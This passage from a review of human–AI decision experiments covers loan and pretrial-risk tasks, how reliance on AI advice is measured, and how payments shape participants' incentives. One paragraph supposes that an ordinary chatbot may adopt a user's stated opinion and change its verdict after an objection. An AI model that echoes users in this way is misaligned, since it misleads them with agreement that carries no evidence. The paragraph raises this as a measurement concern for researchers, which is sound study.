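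The gains make the differences between conditions look larger than they are. Answering 50% every time would score 0.75, and unaided people judging defendants did no better. The model scored only 0.053 higher than they did. Because that gap is so small, an improvement of 0.008 from the plain score to Update raises the gain by almost a third. Green and Chen estimate that people with the plain score would have done as well as those in Update if the model had been about 1% better. The conditions ranked similarly for defendants and loans, which is some reason to take the ranking seriously.

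### First answers that are not unaided

First estimates in the Update condition were clearly more accurate than the control group's, even though both groups worked from the profile alone. They scored 0.772 against 0.750 for defendants and 0.799 against 0.757 for loans. Most of Update's advantage over the control group was therefore present before participants saw the score for the case. Their first estimates were almost as good as those of people who were shown the plain score.

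Green and Chen conclude that participants had learned from the scores on earlier profiles. Initial estimates improved over the 40 cases for defendants, and improved sharply after the first case for loans. People can't learn much from one score about how to weigh income against interest rates, so loan participants may mainly have learned that the risks were lower than they had assumed. That would fit Green and Chen's later experiment, in which seeing scores greatly reduced people's estimates of default risk.

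This is a problem for any design in which participants judge one case after another, because reliance is usually measured from the first answer on each case. For example, a participant might have put a borrower's risk at 50% before the experiment. After seeing several low scores, the participant answers 35%, then sees a score of 25% and settles on 30%. This is recorded as a move halfway to the advice, although the participant has moved 80% of the way from the original 50%. In a yes-or-no task, the same learning could lead the participant to agree with the advice from the start, so no switch would be recorded.

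Green and Chen could detect the effect only because one group never saw a score. In the 2025 loan task with a conversational explainer, even control participants saw the AI's verdict after each first answer, so their first answers on later loans may reflect what they had learned from the AI. Researchers can check for this by comparing early and late first answers, or by giving the same profiles to people who get no advice.

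### Relying on the score when it is right

Green and Chen also tested whether people relied more on the score when it was more accurate. They compared its influence on each estimate with how close the score had come to the actual outcome, for each of the five conditions with advice in both settings. People relied more on the score when it was more accurate in only one of these ten comparisons, for loans with an explanation. In three of the five conditions with defendants, they relied less on the score when it was more accurate. The other six comparisons showed no significant relationship. Participants also could not judge the model's overall accuracy. Where their ratings were related to its performance, they rated it higher when it had done worse.

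It is unclear whether participants could have done much better. Suppose the model correctly gives a 30% risk to each of ten identical defendants, and three of them miss trial. The score counts as fairly accurate for seven and inaccurate for three, but participants could not tell the two groups apart from their profiles. Participants also did not learn the outcomes, except in Feedback. The result is therefore weak evidence that people use advice carelessly. It is evidence against the assumption that a human reviewer will catch a model's mistakes, at least when the reviewer has only the facts in the profile.

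High scores also raised estimates more for Black defendants than for white defendants. When the plain score was higher than the unaided average, its influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. The difference had the same direction in all five conditions with advice and was statistically significant in three. The same researchers had found this tendency in their earlier experiment in *Disparate Interactions*.

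In Update, the difference fell from 0.38 to 0.07, but Green and Chen measured influence there from each participant's own first estimate instead of the control group's average. Because participants did not make those first estimates unaided, the two figures are not strictly comparable. A second measure, the distance between final estimates and the score, avoids this problem. By that measure, the gap between Black and white defendants was 2.3 percentage points with the plain score and 0.6 in Update. Deciding first therefore seems to have reduced the bias.

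Part of the difference may be a response to prior arrests. Black defendants in the sample had an average of 4.6, compared with 2.2 for white defendants. Green and Chen did not show the same record with a different race, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is a response to race itself.

### Stating the AI's accuracy

If people cannot work out how accurate an AI is, researchers can tell them. In the 2023 loan task, He and colleagues gave one group only the AI's verdicts. They told a second group that the system was 75% accurate. A third group also read a comparison, for example that the system was right about as often as a five-day weather forecast, or about as often as French trains are on time.

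Neither the percentage nor the comparison had a significant effect on reliance. Final answers were right 54% of the time with the verdict alone, 55% with the percentage and a significantly lower 48% with a comparison. A follow-up with 248 people, who each saw several kinds of comparison, did not lead to more appropriate reliance either. More than half of the people who saw a comparison in the main experiment criticized it. Some said the percentage was already clear enough, and others did not know how punctual French trains are.

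He and colleagues suggest that participants overestimated their own ability. This is plausible, since they would have done much better by copying the AI, but the study did not measure how accurate participants thought they were. The stated accuracy of 75% may also have made little impression on them. He and colleagues summarize an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which participants predicted whether people wanted a second date. Stating that the AI was 60% or 70% accurate made no difference compared with giving no figure, but stating 90% or 95% increased agreement with the AI. People who are told nothing may already assume that an AI is right about three-quarters of the time. Comparing 75% with no information cannot show how they would react to a much higher or lower figure.

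### Verdicts, scores and reasons

If the AI gives a verdict of approve or reject, researchers can easily count how often participants switch their answers to match it, but participants don't see how much risk the verdict treats as acceptable. A risk score leaves that decision to the participant, so it suits research on how people weigh risk. However, a participant who approves a borrower despite a high score may be ignoring the score or accepting the risk.

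Jakubik and colleagues compared three forms of advice on loan applications. One group saw only a verdict, another also saw the expected profit or loss from each choice, and a third saw how important each fact was to the model. People followed wrong advice 62.0% of the time with the verdict alone, 70.9% with expected returns and 62.5% with the importance of each fact. With only 121 participants, none of these differences was statistically significant. The increase with expected returns came mainly from advice not to lend, perhaps because a predicted loss is hard to ignore. The third group's explanation was unlikely to help anyone spot a mistake, because the importance figures described the model as a whole and were the same for every applicant.

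Cau and Spano compared explanations of individual verdicts in a concurrent task with 288 people. Each group saw one type of explanation: three similar applicants, the contribution of each fact, an if-then rule, or three altered versions of the applicant that would have received the opposite verdict. Another group saw the AI's verdicts without explanations, and a sixth had no AI. Cau and Spano expected the contributions to work best, but that explanation did not improve accuracy compared with the other conditions. The altered applicants were harder to understand, yet they increased reliance when the AI was right and improved overall accuracy. This is more useful than a general rise in reliance, but the result comes from only eight loans, and the AI was right about five of them.

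### A conversational explainer

The 2025 experiment by He and colleagues kept the verdicts the same and varied how people could explore the reasons for them. One group used a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, such as the most influential facts or the smallest change that would reverse the verdict. Another group got the same five through menus in a simple chatbot. A third used a version of the chatbot that also referred to the facts each participant had named as important. The last group could type any question to an assistant built on GPT-4. People in the three chatbot groups had to look at at least two kinds of explanation in each conversation.

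The table shows two opposite effects behind the groups' similar accuracy. The percentages are averages of each participant's own rate.

| Explanation available | Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 57% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 34 minutes |
| Chatbot with menus | 60% | 23% | 52 minutes |
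| Chatbot that referred to the participant's reasons | 52% | 26% | 45 minutes |
| GPT-4 assistant | 48% | 11% | 62 minutes |

All four kinds of explanation made people significantly more likely to give up a right answer when the AI was wrong. Only the menu chatbot made them significantly more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right. The GPT-4 group gave up right answers most often, and significantly more often than the dashboard group, even though its participants spent almost three times as long on the study as those with no explanation. The GPT-4 group was also worse than the other three explanation groups at identifying which facts influenced the model's predictions.

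He and colleagues attribute this to an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something because they have seen an explanation of it. A simpler possible reason is that all of these tools are designed to describe how the model reached its verdict, whether the verdict is right or wrong, and a clear account of a mistake can make the mistake more convincing.

The GPT-4 result needs some caution, partly because He and colleagues added that group as a follow-up outside their preregistered plan. The AI was wrong on only three of the ten loans, so each person had at most three chances to keep a right answer. The assistant also differed from the menu chatbot in several ways, including its wording, the freedom to ask questions and the time people spent with it, and the experiment cannot show which of these mattered.

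### Several advisers at once

Tsuchiya and Baba gave people one, three or five AI advisers in a sequential task. In their first study, 260 participants each judged 50 profiles, predicting either income, reoffending or whether someone wanted a second date. Each adviser was a different decision tree that was right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o turned its main reasons into a short explanation.

Three advisers were better than one for two of the tasks. Accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% for income, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% for dating. Accuracy did not change significantly for reoffending, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to the difficulty of handling divided opinions. Some of the benefit of three advisers may simply come from better advice. If three advisers were each right 70% of the time and made independent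 mistakes, their majority would be right 78% of the time. The real improvement would be smaller because trees trained on the same data do not make independent mistakes.

Agreement among the advisers had a larger effect than their number. When all three disagreed with a participant's first answer about income, the participant switched 84% of the time, compared with 44% when only two did. For reoffending, the figures were 56% and 28%. Participants whose first answer about income was right kept it 21% of the time when all three advisers were wrong, and 60% of the time when the advisers were divided.

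This looks like pressure to conform, which some participants said they felt, but the researchers did not assign agreement at random. The panel agreed when a profile led all the trees to the same verdict, and unanimous verdicts were more often right. Following them was therefore a good strategy in general, even though it failed badly when the whole panel was wrong. Researchers could test the effect of agreement directly by scripting the verdicts, showing the same profile with a unanimous panel to some people and a divided panel to others.

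In a second study, 88 new participants saw three advisers with human faces, names and a conversational tone, which a separate check confirmed made them seem more human. Tsuchiya and Baba compared these participants with the three-adviser groups from the first study and found no significant difference in accuracy or reliance on any task. On the reoffending task, people switched 41% of the time with the humanlike advisers and 40% with the plain ones. With about 30 people in each group, a moderate effect could have gone undetected. The study also changed faces, names and tone together, so one of them could still matter on its own. Tsuchiya and Baba cite earlier work in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced over-reliance, which suggests that the confidence of the wording may matter more than its friendliness.

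In both of these experiments, the language model only put into words a verdict that another program had already produced. The advice did not depend on the participant's first answer, and the model could not change the verdict when the participant objected. An ordinary chatbot asked about a loan can take the user's first answer into account and change its verdict after an objection. It may adopt the user's opinion, and its agreement would then be very weak evidence about the applicant. A sequential experiment could detect this by recording the chatbot's verdict before and after it is shown the participant's first answer.

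## How reliance is measured

Most measures of reliance count how often a participant followed right advice and wrong advice. The measures differ in which cases they include and what they divide by. The same participant can therefore appear to follow the AI too much on one measure and too little on another.

### One participant and twenty applicants

Suppose a participant judges 20 loan applicants in a sequential task. The participant's initial answers are correct for 12 applicants, and the AI's advice is correct for 14. The advice then leads the participant to change six answers.

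| Who was right at first | Applicants | What the participant did next | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 8 | Kept all 8 answers | 8 |
| Only the AI | 6 | Switched to the AI's answer on 3 | 3 |
| Only the participant | 4 | Switched to the AI's answer on 3 | 1 |
| Neither | 2 | Kept both answers | 0 |

The participant gets 12 of 20 answers right, or 60%. The advice led the participant to correct three mistakes and make three new ones, so the score is the same as it would have been without advice, and lower than the AI's 70%.

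| Measure | Formula | In the example | Needs a first answer without advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI's ÷ all cases | 16/20 = 80% | No |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases where the first answer differed from the AI's | 6/10 = 60% | Yes |
| Over-reliance | Wrong verdicts followed ÷ all wrong verdicts | 5/6 = 83% | No |
| Under-reliance | Right verdicts rejected ÷ all right verdicts | 3/14 = 21% | No |
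| Relative AI reliance | Switches to right advice ÷ cases where only the AI was right at first | 3/6 = 0.5 | Yes |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept ÷ cases where only the participant was right at first | 1/4 = 0.25 | Yes |
| Weight of advice | (Final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate) | Needs numerical answers | Yes |

If half of a participant's first answers already matched the AI's, an agreement fraction of 80% overstates how much they relied on it. For this kind of reason, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy treated switching to the AI's answer after an initial disagreement as the stricter measure in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020). *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) likewise holds that all cases in which the first answer and the advice agree give no information about reliance.

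The over-reliance figure has a similar problem because it includes mistakes that the AI did not cause. In two of the five cases where the participant "followed" a wrong verdict, they had already misjudged the applicant alone. The AI may have strengthened those mistakes by confirming them. In a concurrent design, researchers cannot separate these two cases from the other three, because participants give no answer before seeing the AI's advice.

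Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* by counting only the cases in which either the participant's first answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both. Relative AI reliance is the share of the participant's initial mistakes that right advice corrected, and relative self-reliance is the share of initially right answers that the participant kept despite wrong advice. In their 2025 loan experiment, He and colleagues reported both measures. The change matters most for under-reliance. The participant rejected only 3 of 14 right verdicts, but 8 of the 14 repeated what the participant already thought, so the participant rejected half of the six that could have helped.

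These measures rest on few cases. The participant's relative self-reliance depends on four applicants, and keeping one more right answer would have doubled it to 0.5. In an experiment with ten loans where three of the AI's verdicts are wrong, relative self-reliance is undefined for anyone who also misjudges those three at first, because the formula divides by zero. Researchers can still average over the other participants, but they did better at first on the loans that the AI got wrong.

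The 37% in the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues is based on weight of advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that this is the only common measure that extends to numerical answers. With yes-or-no answers, weight of advice can only be 0 or 1.

### Three meanings of appropriate reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, nearly all with lay participants, that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. The experiments used three definitions of appropriate reliance. Ten used what the review calls the traditional view, ten used the "appropriateness" view of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a "dominance" view, which is based on whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the decision. The definitions give these labels when applied to the 20 applicants:

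| First answer | AI | Final answer | Applicants | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 8 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 3 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 3 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
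| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 1 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 2 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

In the traditional view, the participant relied appropriately on the advice for 12 of the 20 applicants, which is also the number of right final answers. When there are only two possible answers, a participant can end up right only by following right advice or rejecting wrong advice, so the traditional measure is the same as accuracy.

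Appropriate reliance can rise without any improvement in judgment, because when the AI is usually right, people score higher by following it more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 with another. But they also made people more willing to follow the AI in general, and this effect did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against reading the increase as a better ability to tell right advice from wrong.

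The dominance view complicates the vocabulary by counting a switch from a wrong answer to a right one as a kind of over-reliance. Even researchers who use the word in its ordinary sense may calculate it differently. The formulas in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divide both over-reliance and under-reliance by the number of initial disagreements. With those formulas, the participant's over-reliance is 30% instead of 83%, and under-reliance is 30% instead of 21%, for the same behavior. A reader who compares percentages from two papers without checking the formulas could easily mistake a difference in calculation for a difference in behavior.

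Researchers also disagree about when the newer measures apply. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), the appropriateness view defines appropriate reliance only when the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. The participant with the 20 applicants scored 60%, below the AI's 70%, so on this reading the two ratios would describe reliance that was not appropriate.

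Raees and Papangelis conclude that there is little consensus on how to measure reliance and ask researchers to standardize their measures. The most common measure in their 22 experiments was accuracy, which 16 reported. Thirteen reported over-reliance, but only eight reported under-reliance. This imbalance could make an intervention that increases skepticism look better than it is, because the results would show a drop in over-reliance but might not show a rise in under-reliance.

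### How much people follow, and how well they choose

Two people can have the same accuracy even if one relies on the AI much more than the other. Suppose an AI gives ten verdicts and seven are right. Someone who rejects only one verdict, which happens to be right, finishes with six right answers. Someone who rejects seven verdicts, including all three wrong ones, also finishes with six.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, developed a way to tell such people apart in concurrent designs. It needs only three numbers: the AI's accuracy, the share of verdicts that people followed, and their final accuracy. If people follow verdicts without any ability to tell right from wrong, their expected accuracy in a yes-or-no task is

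share followed × AI's accuracy + share rejected × (1 − AI's accuracy)

The participant with the 20 applicants followed 80% of the verdicts of an AI that was right 70% of the time. Following the same share at random would give an expected accuracy of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%, slightly better than the participant's 60%. Depending on which verdicts the participant rejected, accuracy could have ranged from 50% to 90%.

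Schoeffer and colleagues turn this into a quality score, Q, which is 0 for the worst possible accuracy for a given share of verdicts followed and 1 for the best. The participant's Q is (60 − 50) ÷ (90 − 50), or 0.25. They also calculated Q for published experiments. In one by Liu and colleagues, people followed 86% to 88% of the verdicts of an AI that was right about 67% of the time. The people were right about 61% of the time, close to what following the AI at random would produce, and Q was 0.29 with one type of explanation and 0.22 with another. In an experiment by Schoeffer, in which the AI was right 57% of the time, Q was between 0.50 and 0.53.

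Q isn't quite suited to comparing experiments with different AI systems, although Schoeffer and colleagues recommend it for that. By their formulas, someone who follows the AI's verdicts at random gets a Q of about 0.33 in the first experiment and 0.43 in the second. Part of the difference in Q between the two groups therefore comes from the AIs. Comparing each group with random following is fairer, and by that standard the second group still did better.

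Participants can easily outperform the AI by luck. If the AI gets seven of ten verdicts right, a person who rejects one at random has a 30% chance of beating it, and a person who rejects three at random has an 18% chance. Loan experiments commonly give each person ten cases, so a fair number of participants will outperform the AI without having noticed anything it missed.

Schoeffer and colleagues define over-reliance as following a larger share of the AI's verdicts than the AI gets right. By this definition, a participant who follows 80% of the verdicts over-relies if the AI is right 70% of the time. The definition depends only on how many verdicts a person follows, so someone can follow every wrong verdict without over-relying.

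*Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes the same separation with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people tell a signal from noise. One number measures how well a person distinguishes right advice from wrong, and another measures the person's general tendency to accept advice. A tendency to accept advice improves the result when the AI is more accurate than the person, even if the person cannot tell right advice from wrong, but it can make the result worse when the person is more accurate.

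### The measure of Guo and colleagues

In the 20-applicant example, the participant would have been right more often by following the AI every time, which suggests too little reliance. Yet the participant followed five of the AI's six wrong verdicts, which is too much reliance by the usual definition. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out the same contradiction in published research, where people with AI advice often do worse than the AI alone, yet researchers attribute the loss mainly to over-reliance.

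Researchers usually judge reliance by how each case turned out. If an AI recommends approving applicants who each have a 10% risk of default, following it is sensible, but about one in ten of them will default, and following the AI in those cases is counted as over-reliance. Fok and Weld object to this "outcome-graded" reliance in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They prefer to ask whether the participant followed the AI when it could be expected to do better than the participant.

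Guo and colleagues made this idea precise. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own first answer, which is the same as the switch fraction. They then compare the person with an imaginary rational decision-maker, who sees the profile, the person's first answer and the AI's verdict, and chooses between the two answers in the best way the information allows. Four scores are needed:

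- B is the participant's actual score.
- R₀ is the score from always using the same source, either the participant's first answers or the AI, whichever is better.
- R is the rational decision-maker's score.
- Rₘ is the best score that anyone could get while switching to the AI exactly as often as the participant did.

Two losses follow from these:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

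Reliance loss comes from switching too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from switching on the wrong cases. Dividing each loss by R − R₀ expresses it as a share of what a rational decision-maker could gain by combining the two sources.

R depends on how much the profile reveals. The table shows two extremes for the 20 applicants. Each right answer earns one point, and scores are percentages.

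| | The profile shows whose answer is right | The profile gives no clue |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's score (B) | 60% | 60% |
| Better single source, here the AI (R₀) | 70% | 70% |
| Rational decision-maker (R) | 90% | 70% |
| Best score with six switches (Rₘ) | 90% | 66% |
| Best number of switches | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In the first column, the participant switched exactly as often as the rational decision-maker would, but on the wrong applicants. Reliance loss is zero, and the whole shortfall of 30 percentage points is discrimination loss. In the second column, nobody could know which of the ten disagreements the AI had right, and the best policy is to follow it on all of them because it is right on six. The participant therefore under-relied. That accounts for 4 of the 10 points lost, and the other 6 come from choosing slightly worse than at random, which could be bad luck with so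 few cases. (The formulas themselves don't work here, because there is nothing to gain from combining the sources and R − R₀ is zero.)

The same answers therefore show the right level of reliance under one assumption and too little under the other, while the traditional measure gives 83% over-reliance under both. Real profiles lie between these two cases, and researchers have to estimate where before they can say that people follow AI too much.

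Guo and colleagues applied the measure to three published experiments. In the first, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was so much better than people that even a rational decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the human answers, so Guo and colleagues conclude that the task was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI do better together. Telling people the AI's accuracy worked better than highlighting the words behind its verdict. Guo and colleagues found that this may be because people who knew the accuracy had a lower discrimination loss, since reliance loss was similar in the two groups.

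The second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, used multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not improve performance further, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had led people to rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. If that is right, lowering people's general confidence in the AI would hardly help, and a helpful explanation would have to show when the AI is likely to fail.

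The strength of this conclusion depends on the estimate of R. Almost every question or profile in such an experiment is unique, so researchers cannot observe how often the AI is right on cases exactly like it. For their main results, Guo and colleagues assumed that the rational decision-maker knew how each case turned out. They acknowledge that this sets an upper limit, and it can make discrimination loss look larger than anyone could have avoided. They also repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which sets a lower limit, and they report that the results supported the same conclusions.

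The measure also assumes that participants formed an independent opinion before considering the advice, and it allows only a choice between their own answer and the AI's. It cannot show whether participants misjudged the AI's ability on a case or their own ability.

### What a yes-or-no answer hides

In the third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalyzed, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants saw defendants' profiles and predicted rearrest both as a probability and as a yes-or-no answer. With advice, their probabilities scored better than those of people without it, but their yes-or-no predictions were about as good as before. Someone who had collected only the yes-or-no answers would have concluded that the advice had little effect.

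A change of opinion, however large, shows up in a yes-or-no answer only if it crosses the line between approving and rejecting. Suppose a participant rejects applicants whose risk of default they put above 50%. For one applicant, the participant first estimates the risk at 10%, sees a risk score of 60% and moves to 45%. The weight of advice is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.7, which is far above the average in experiments on advice, but the participant approves both times, so the advice appears to have had no effect. For another applicant, the participant moves from 48% to 52% after seeing the same score. The weight of advice is 4 ÷ 12, or 0.33, but the decision changes from approve to reject, which counts as a complete switch.

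Participants are more likely to switch their decision after seeing the AI's advice if their initial judgment was close to their threshold for approval. An experiment with many borderline applicants will therefore record more switches than one with clear cases, even if participants give the advice the same weight in both. The threshold also varies between people and with the payoffs, and participants seldom state it.

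Probabilities contain more information than yes-or-no answers, and researchers can encourage participants to report them honestly. Under a proper scoring rule, such as the squared-error score that Green and Chen used, people earn the most on average by reporting the probability they actually believe. A yes-or-no task gives the same reward for every belief on the same side of the decision threshold, so a participant has no reason to work out whether a risk is 10% or 45%.

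Researchers who want to know how advice affects decisions still have to ask for a yes-or-no answer, even if they also ask for probabilities. In Fogliato and colleagues' data, no single cutoff linked probabilities to predictions, and people who gave the same probability sometimes made different predictions. Green and Chen's experiment with government loans showed that advice can also change how people act on a given risk. The probabilities help researchers see whether people changed their opinion without changing their decision.

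The reanalysis also bears on whether people should answer before they see the advice. Fogliato and colleagues had found no clear difference in accuracy between people who answered first and people who saw the AI's estimate from the start. Guo and colleagues found that answering first brought people closer to the ideal level of reliance but made them slightly worse at choosing when to follow the AI. The two effects would partly cancel out in a comparison of accuracy.

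### Could participants have known better?

To say that participants relied on an AI badly, researchers need to know what a good decision would have been, given what the participants knew. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that many experiments didn't give participants enough information to make a good decision. Their paper shares its theory with the measure by Guo and colleagues, which Hullman and Hartline also worked on.

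Their test is whether a perfectly rational participant could have worked out the best answer. That participant would need to know the possible answers, how the researchers will score them, and enough about the cases and the AI to estimate the probability of each outcome. Knowing the AI's accuracy is not enough. Suppose 10 of 20 applicants default, and an AI with 70% accuracy makes three mistakes of each kind. Seven of its ten rejections are then right. If only six of the 20 default, an AI with the same accuracy might catch four of them and wrongly reject four other applicants, so only half of its rejections are right. A participant who knows only that the AI is 70% accurate cannot tell which situation applies.

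Hullman and colleagues examined 46 experiments published between 2018 and 2021, taken from the survey by Lai and colleagues. Seven dealt only with perceptions or matters of taste. The other 39 all drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, such as over-reliance.

| Did participants have enough information to identify the best decision? | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Yes, in every condition | 7 |
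| Yes, in some conditions | 3 |
| No | 25 |
| Unclear from the paper | 4 |

At most 14 of the 39 experiments could support their conclusions about bad decisions, and only 10 clearly met the standard in at least one condition. A common fault was telling participants the AI's accuracy on other data and then showing them cases on which it did better or worse, as in Cau and Spano's loan task. Only seven of the 39 used the same rule to reward answers and to analyze them. The exact numbers involve some judgment, because two authors divided the experiments between them and discussed only the difficult ones.

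Many results remain valid despite the criticism. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomized experiment can show that advice or explanations changed how often people switched or how often they were right. Showing that people without the advice were biased or decided badly requires more information.

Hullman and colleagues argue that when participants draw on their own knowledge, the experiment also tests how well their assumptions happen to match the dataset. For example, someone who judges 1994 incomes by today's salaries makes mistakes that have nothing to do with AI. Hullman and colleagues propose treating the participant's first answer as one more piece of information and judging only the choice between that answer and the AI's. Guo and colleagues use this approach.

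The nearest thing to a published rebuttal is *Are Cognitive Biases as Important as they Seem for Data Visualization?* (2025), which argues that when people depart from the rational model they are judged against, the model may be wrong for the task. It draws on the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who holds that the value of a rule of thumb depends on the environment in which people use it. Readers raised related doubts when Jessica Hullman outlined an early version of the argument on a statistics blog. One wrote that much of the difficulty in real decisions is in choosing goals and valuing each outcome, before considering any probabilities. Another asked whether people who make critical decisions use this theory at all.

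Hullman replied that even if decision-makers don't need the theory, researchers do, because they have to know what problem they are studying. The 2024 paper adds that anyone who rejects the standard should defend another one just as carefully. This is a good answer for experiments, where researchers choose the scoring and could explain it. The objection about values is stronger outside experiments. No one can tell a judge exactly how much weight to give a day in jail, so there may be no agreed best answer against which to compare the judge's decision.

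In a yes-or-no task, whichever of two sources is right more often overall is also right more often when they disagree, because the cases on which they agree add equally to both scores. A participant who knows that the AI is right 70% of the time and that their own answers are right 60% of the time has good reason to switch to the AI's answer whenever the two differ, unless something about the applicant suggests otherwise. Participants need both numbers to make this comparison, which may be one reason why stating the AI's accuracy had no significant effect on reliance in He and colleagues' 2023 loan task.

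## Stakes: what participants gain or lose

### Three things called stakes

Researchers may call a task high-stakes because its scenario is serious, because participants can win or lose money, or because the decision has real consequences for somebody else. Approve-or-reject experiments usually have only the first two kinds of stakes, because they use cases that ended before the experiment began.

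Most experiments combine a serious story with a fixed payment and vary something else, such as the explanation. The few that vary the stakes change the participant's payment, and occasionally the story as well. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) reviewed 83 papers. Of the 65 quantitative studies, 20 gave participants something real to gain or lose. In 12 of these it was money, and in three it was a wait of a few seconds after each wrong decision. Forty-eight studies used virtual stakes, such as game points, a simulated car crash or danger to an imaginary teammate, and 12 had nothing at stake. All the real incentives that the review describes affect only the participant.

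### When a loan is worth approving

The payment rule also determines which answer is best. Suppose a lender earns 1 if a borrower repays, loses 4 if the borrower defaults, and neither gains nor loses by refusing the loan. If p is the probability of repayment, then on average

result of approving = p × 1 − (1 − p) × 4 = 5p − 4

This is above zero only when p is more than 0.8, so the lender should approve applicants who are more than 80% likely to repay and refuse everyone else. This 80% is the decision threshold, the probability at which the better choice changes.

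Now suppose a participant judges the same applicants for a flat bonus of 10 cents per correct answer. Approving earns the bonus with probability p, and rejecting earns it with probability 1 − p, so approving is better whenever p is above 50%, regardless of the size of the bonus.

| Chance that the applicant repays | Lender's average result from approving | Participant's average bonus for approving | Participant's average bonus for rejecting |
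|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.5 | 9 cents | 1 cent |
| 70% | −0.5 | 7 cents | 3 cents |
| 40% | −2.0 | 4 cents | 6 cents |

The participant and the lender should make different choices about the second applicant. A flat bonus rewards participants for approving applicants with a 50% to 80% chance of repaying, all of whom this lender should refuse. That range can include many people. Borrowers repaid 74% of the 300 loans in the sample Green and Chen used in 2019. A participant who approved all of them would be right 74% of the time, but a lender with these gains and losses would lose an average of 0.30 per loan.

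With a larger flat bonus, a participant who thinks like a lender and refuses the second applicant gives up more money, so raising the bonus does not make the task more like lending. Researchers also record that refusal as under-reliance if the AI recommended approval and the borrower repaid, even though refusing was the right decision for the lender.

Adding a penalty for wrong answers doesn't solve the problem if the penalty is the same for both kinds of mistake. If a right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 20, the threshold is still 50%. To get participants to decide as this lender should, researchers would have to award 1 point for each approved loan that the borrower repays, deduct 4 for each default, and award nothing for a rejection.

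### Paying for honest estimates

Green and Chen avoided choosing a threshold by asking for a probability instead of a decision. They paid participants $2 for taking part and up to 5 cents for each of 40 cases, in proportion to the squared-error score, or Brier score, that they also used to measure accuracy:

payment = [1 − (estimate − outcome)²] × 5 cents

To see why the rule encourages honesty, suppose a participant believes that the risk is q but reports r. The outcome will be 1 with probability q and 0 with probability 1 − q, so the participant can expect a score of

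1 − q(1 − r)² − (1 − q)r² = 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)²

The participant controls only the last term, which is zero when r equals q and reduces the score otherwise. Someone who believes the risk is 30% can expect 3.95 cents for reporting 30%, 3.75 cents for 50% and 3.5 cents for 0%. Green and Chen explained in the tutorial that exaggerating and playing safe both lower expected pay, and they included a question about this in a comprehension test.

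The rule gives participants no reason to misreport what they believe, but little reason to work hard at forming a belief. A participant who ignores the cases and answers 50% every time is certain to earn $1.50 of the possible $2. Copying the model's estimates would earn about $1.61 for defendants and $1.65 for loans. A participant could therefore expect to gain at most around 15 cents for the whole session by following the model instead.

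### How researchers set the payment

Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 studies of crowd workers making decisions with AI, published up to November 2023. They report that 47 studies described both base pay and a bonus, 41 only base pay, and five only a bonus, although their other totals imply 36 with only base pay. Eight studies did not mention payment. Researchers mostly gave no reason for the amounts. A few justified base pay by citing a minimum wage or the recruitment platform's recommendation, but researchers rarely explained the size of a bonus.

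The rules for earning a bonus also differ. Some researchers pay for each right answer. In one study in the review, participants earned 5 cents for a right answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one. Others pay a fixed sum to everyone who reaches a target, as Dressel and Farid did when they paid $5 for 65% accuracy. Workers in that experiment needed 33 right answers out of 50 and could see a running score. After 33 right answers, which secured the bonus, or 18 mistakes, which ruled it out, a worker had no financial reason to read the remaining profiles.

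Only 12 of the 97 papers discussed how payment might have affected their results, and only five discussed how they had explained it to participants. Kaur and colleagues propose a five-step framework to make these choices deliberate:

1. State what the payment is for, such as fair compensation, careful reading or imitating real stakes.
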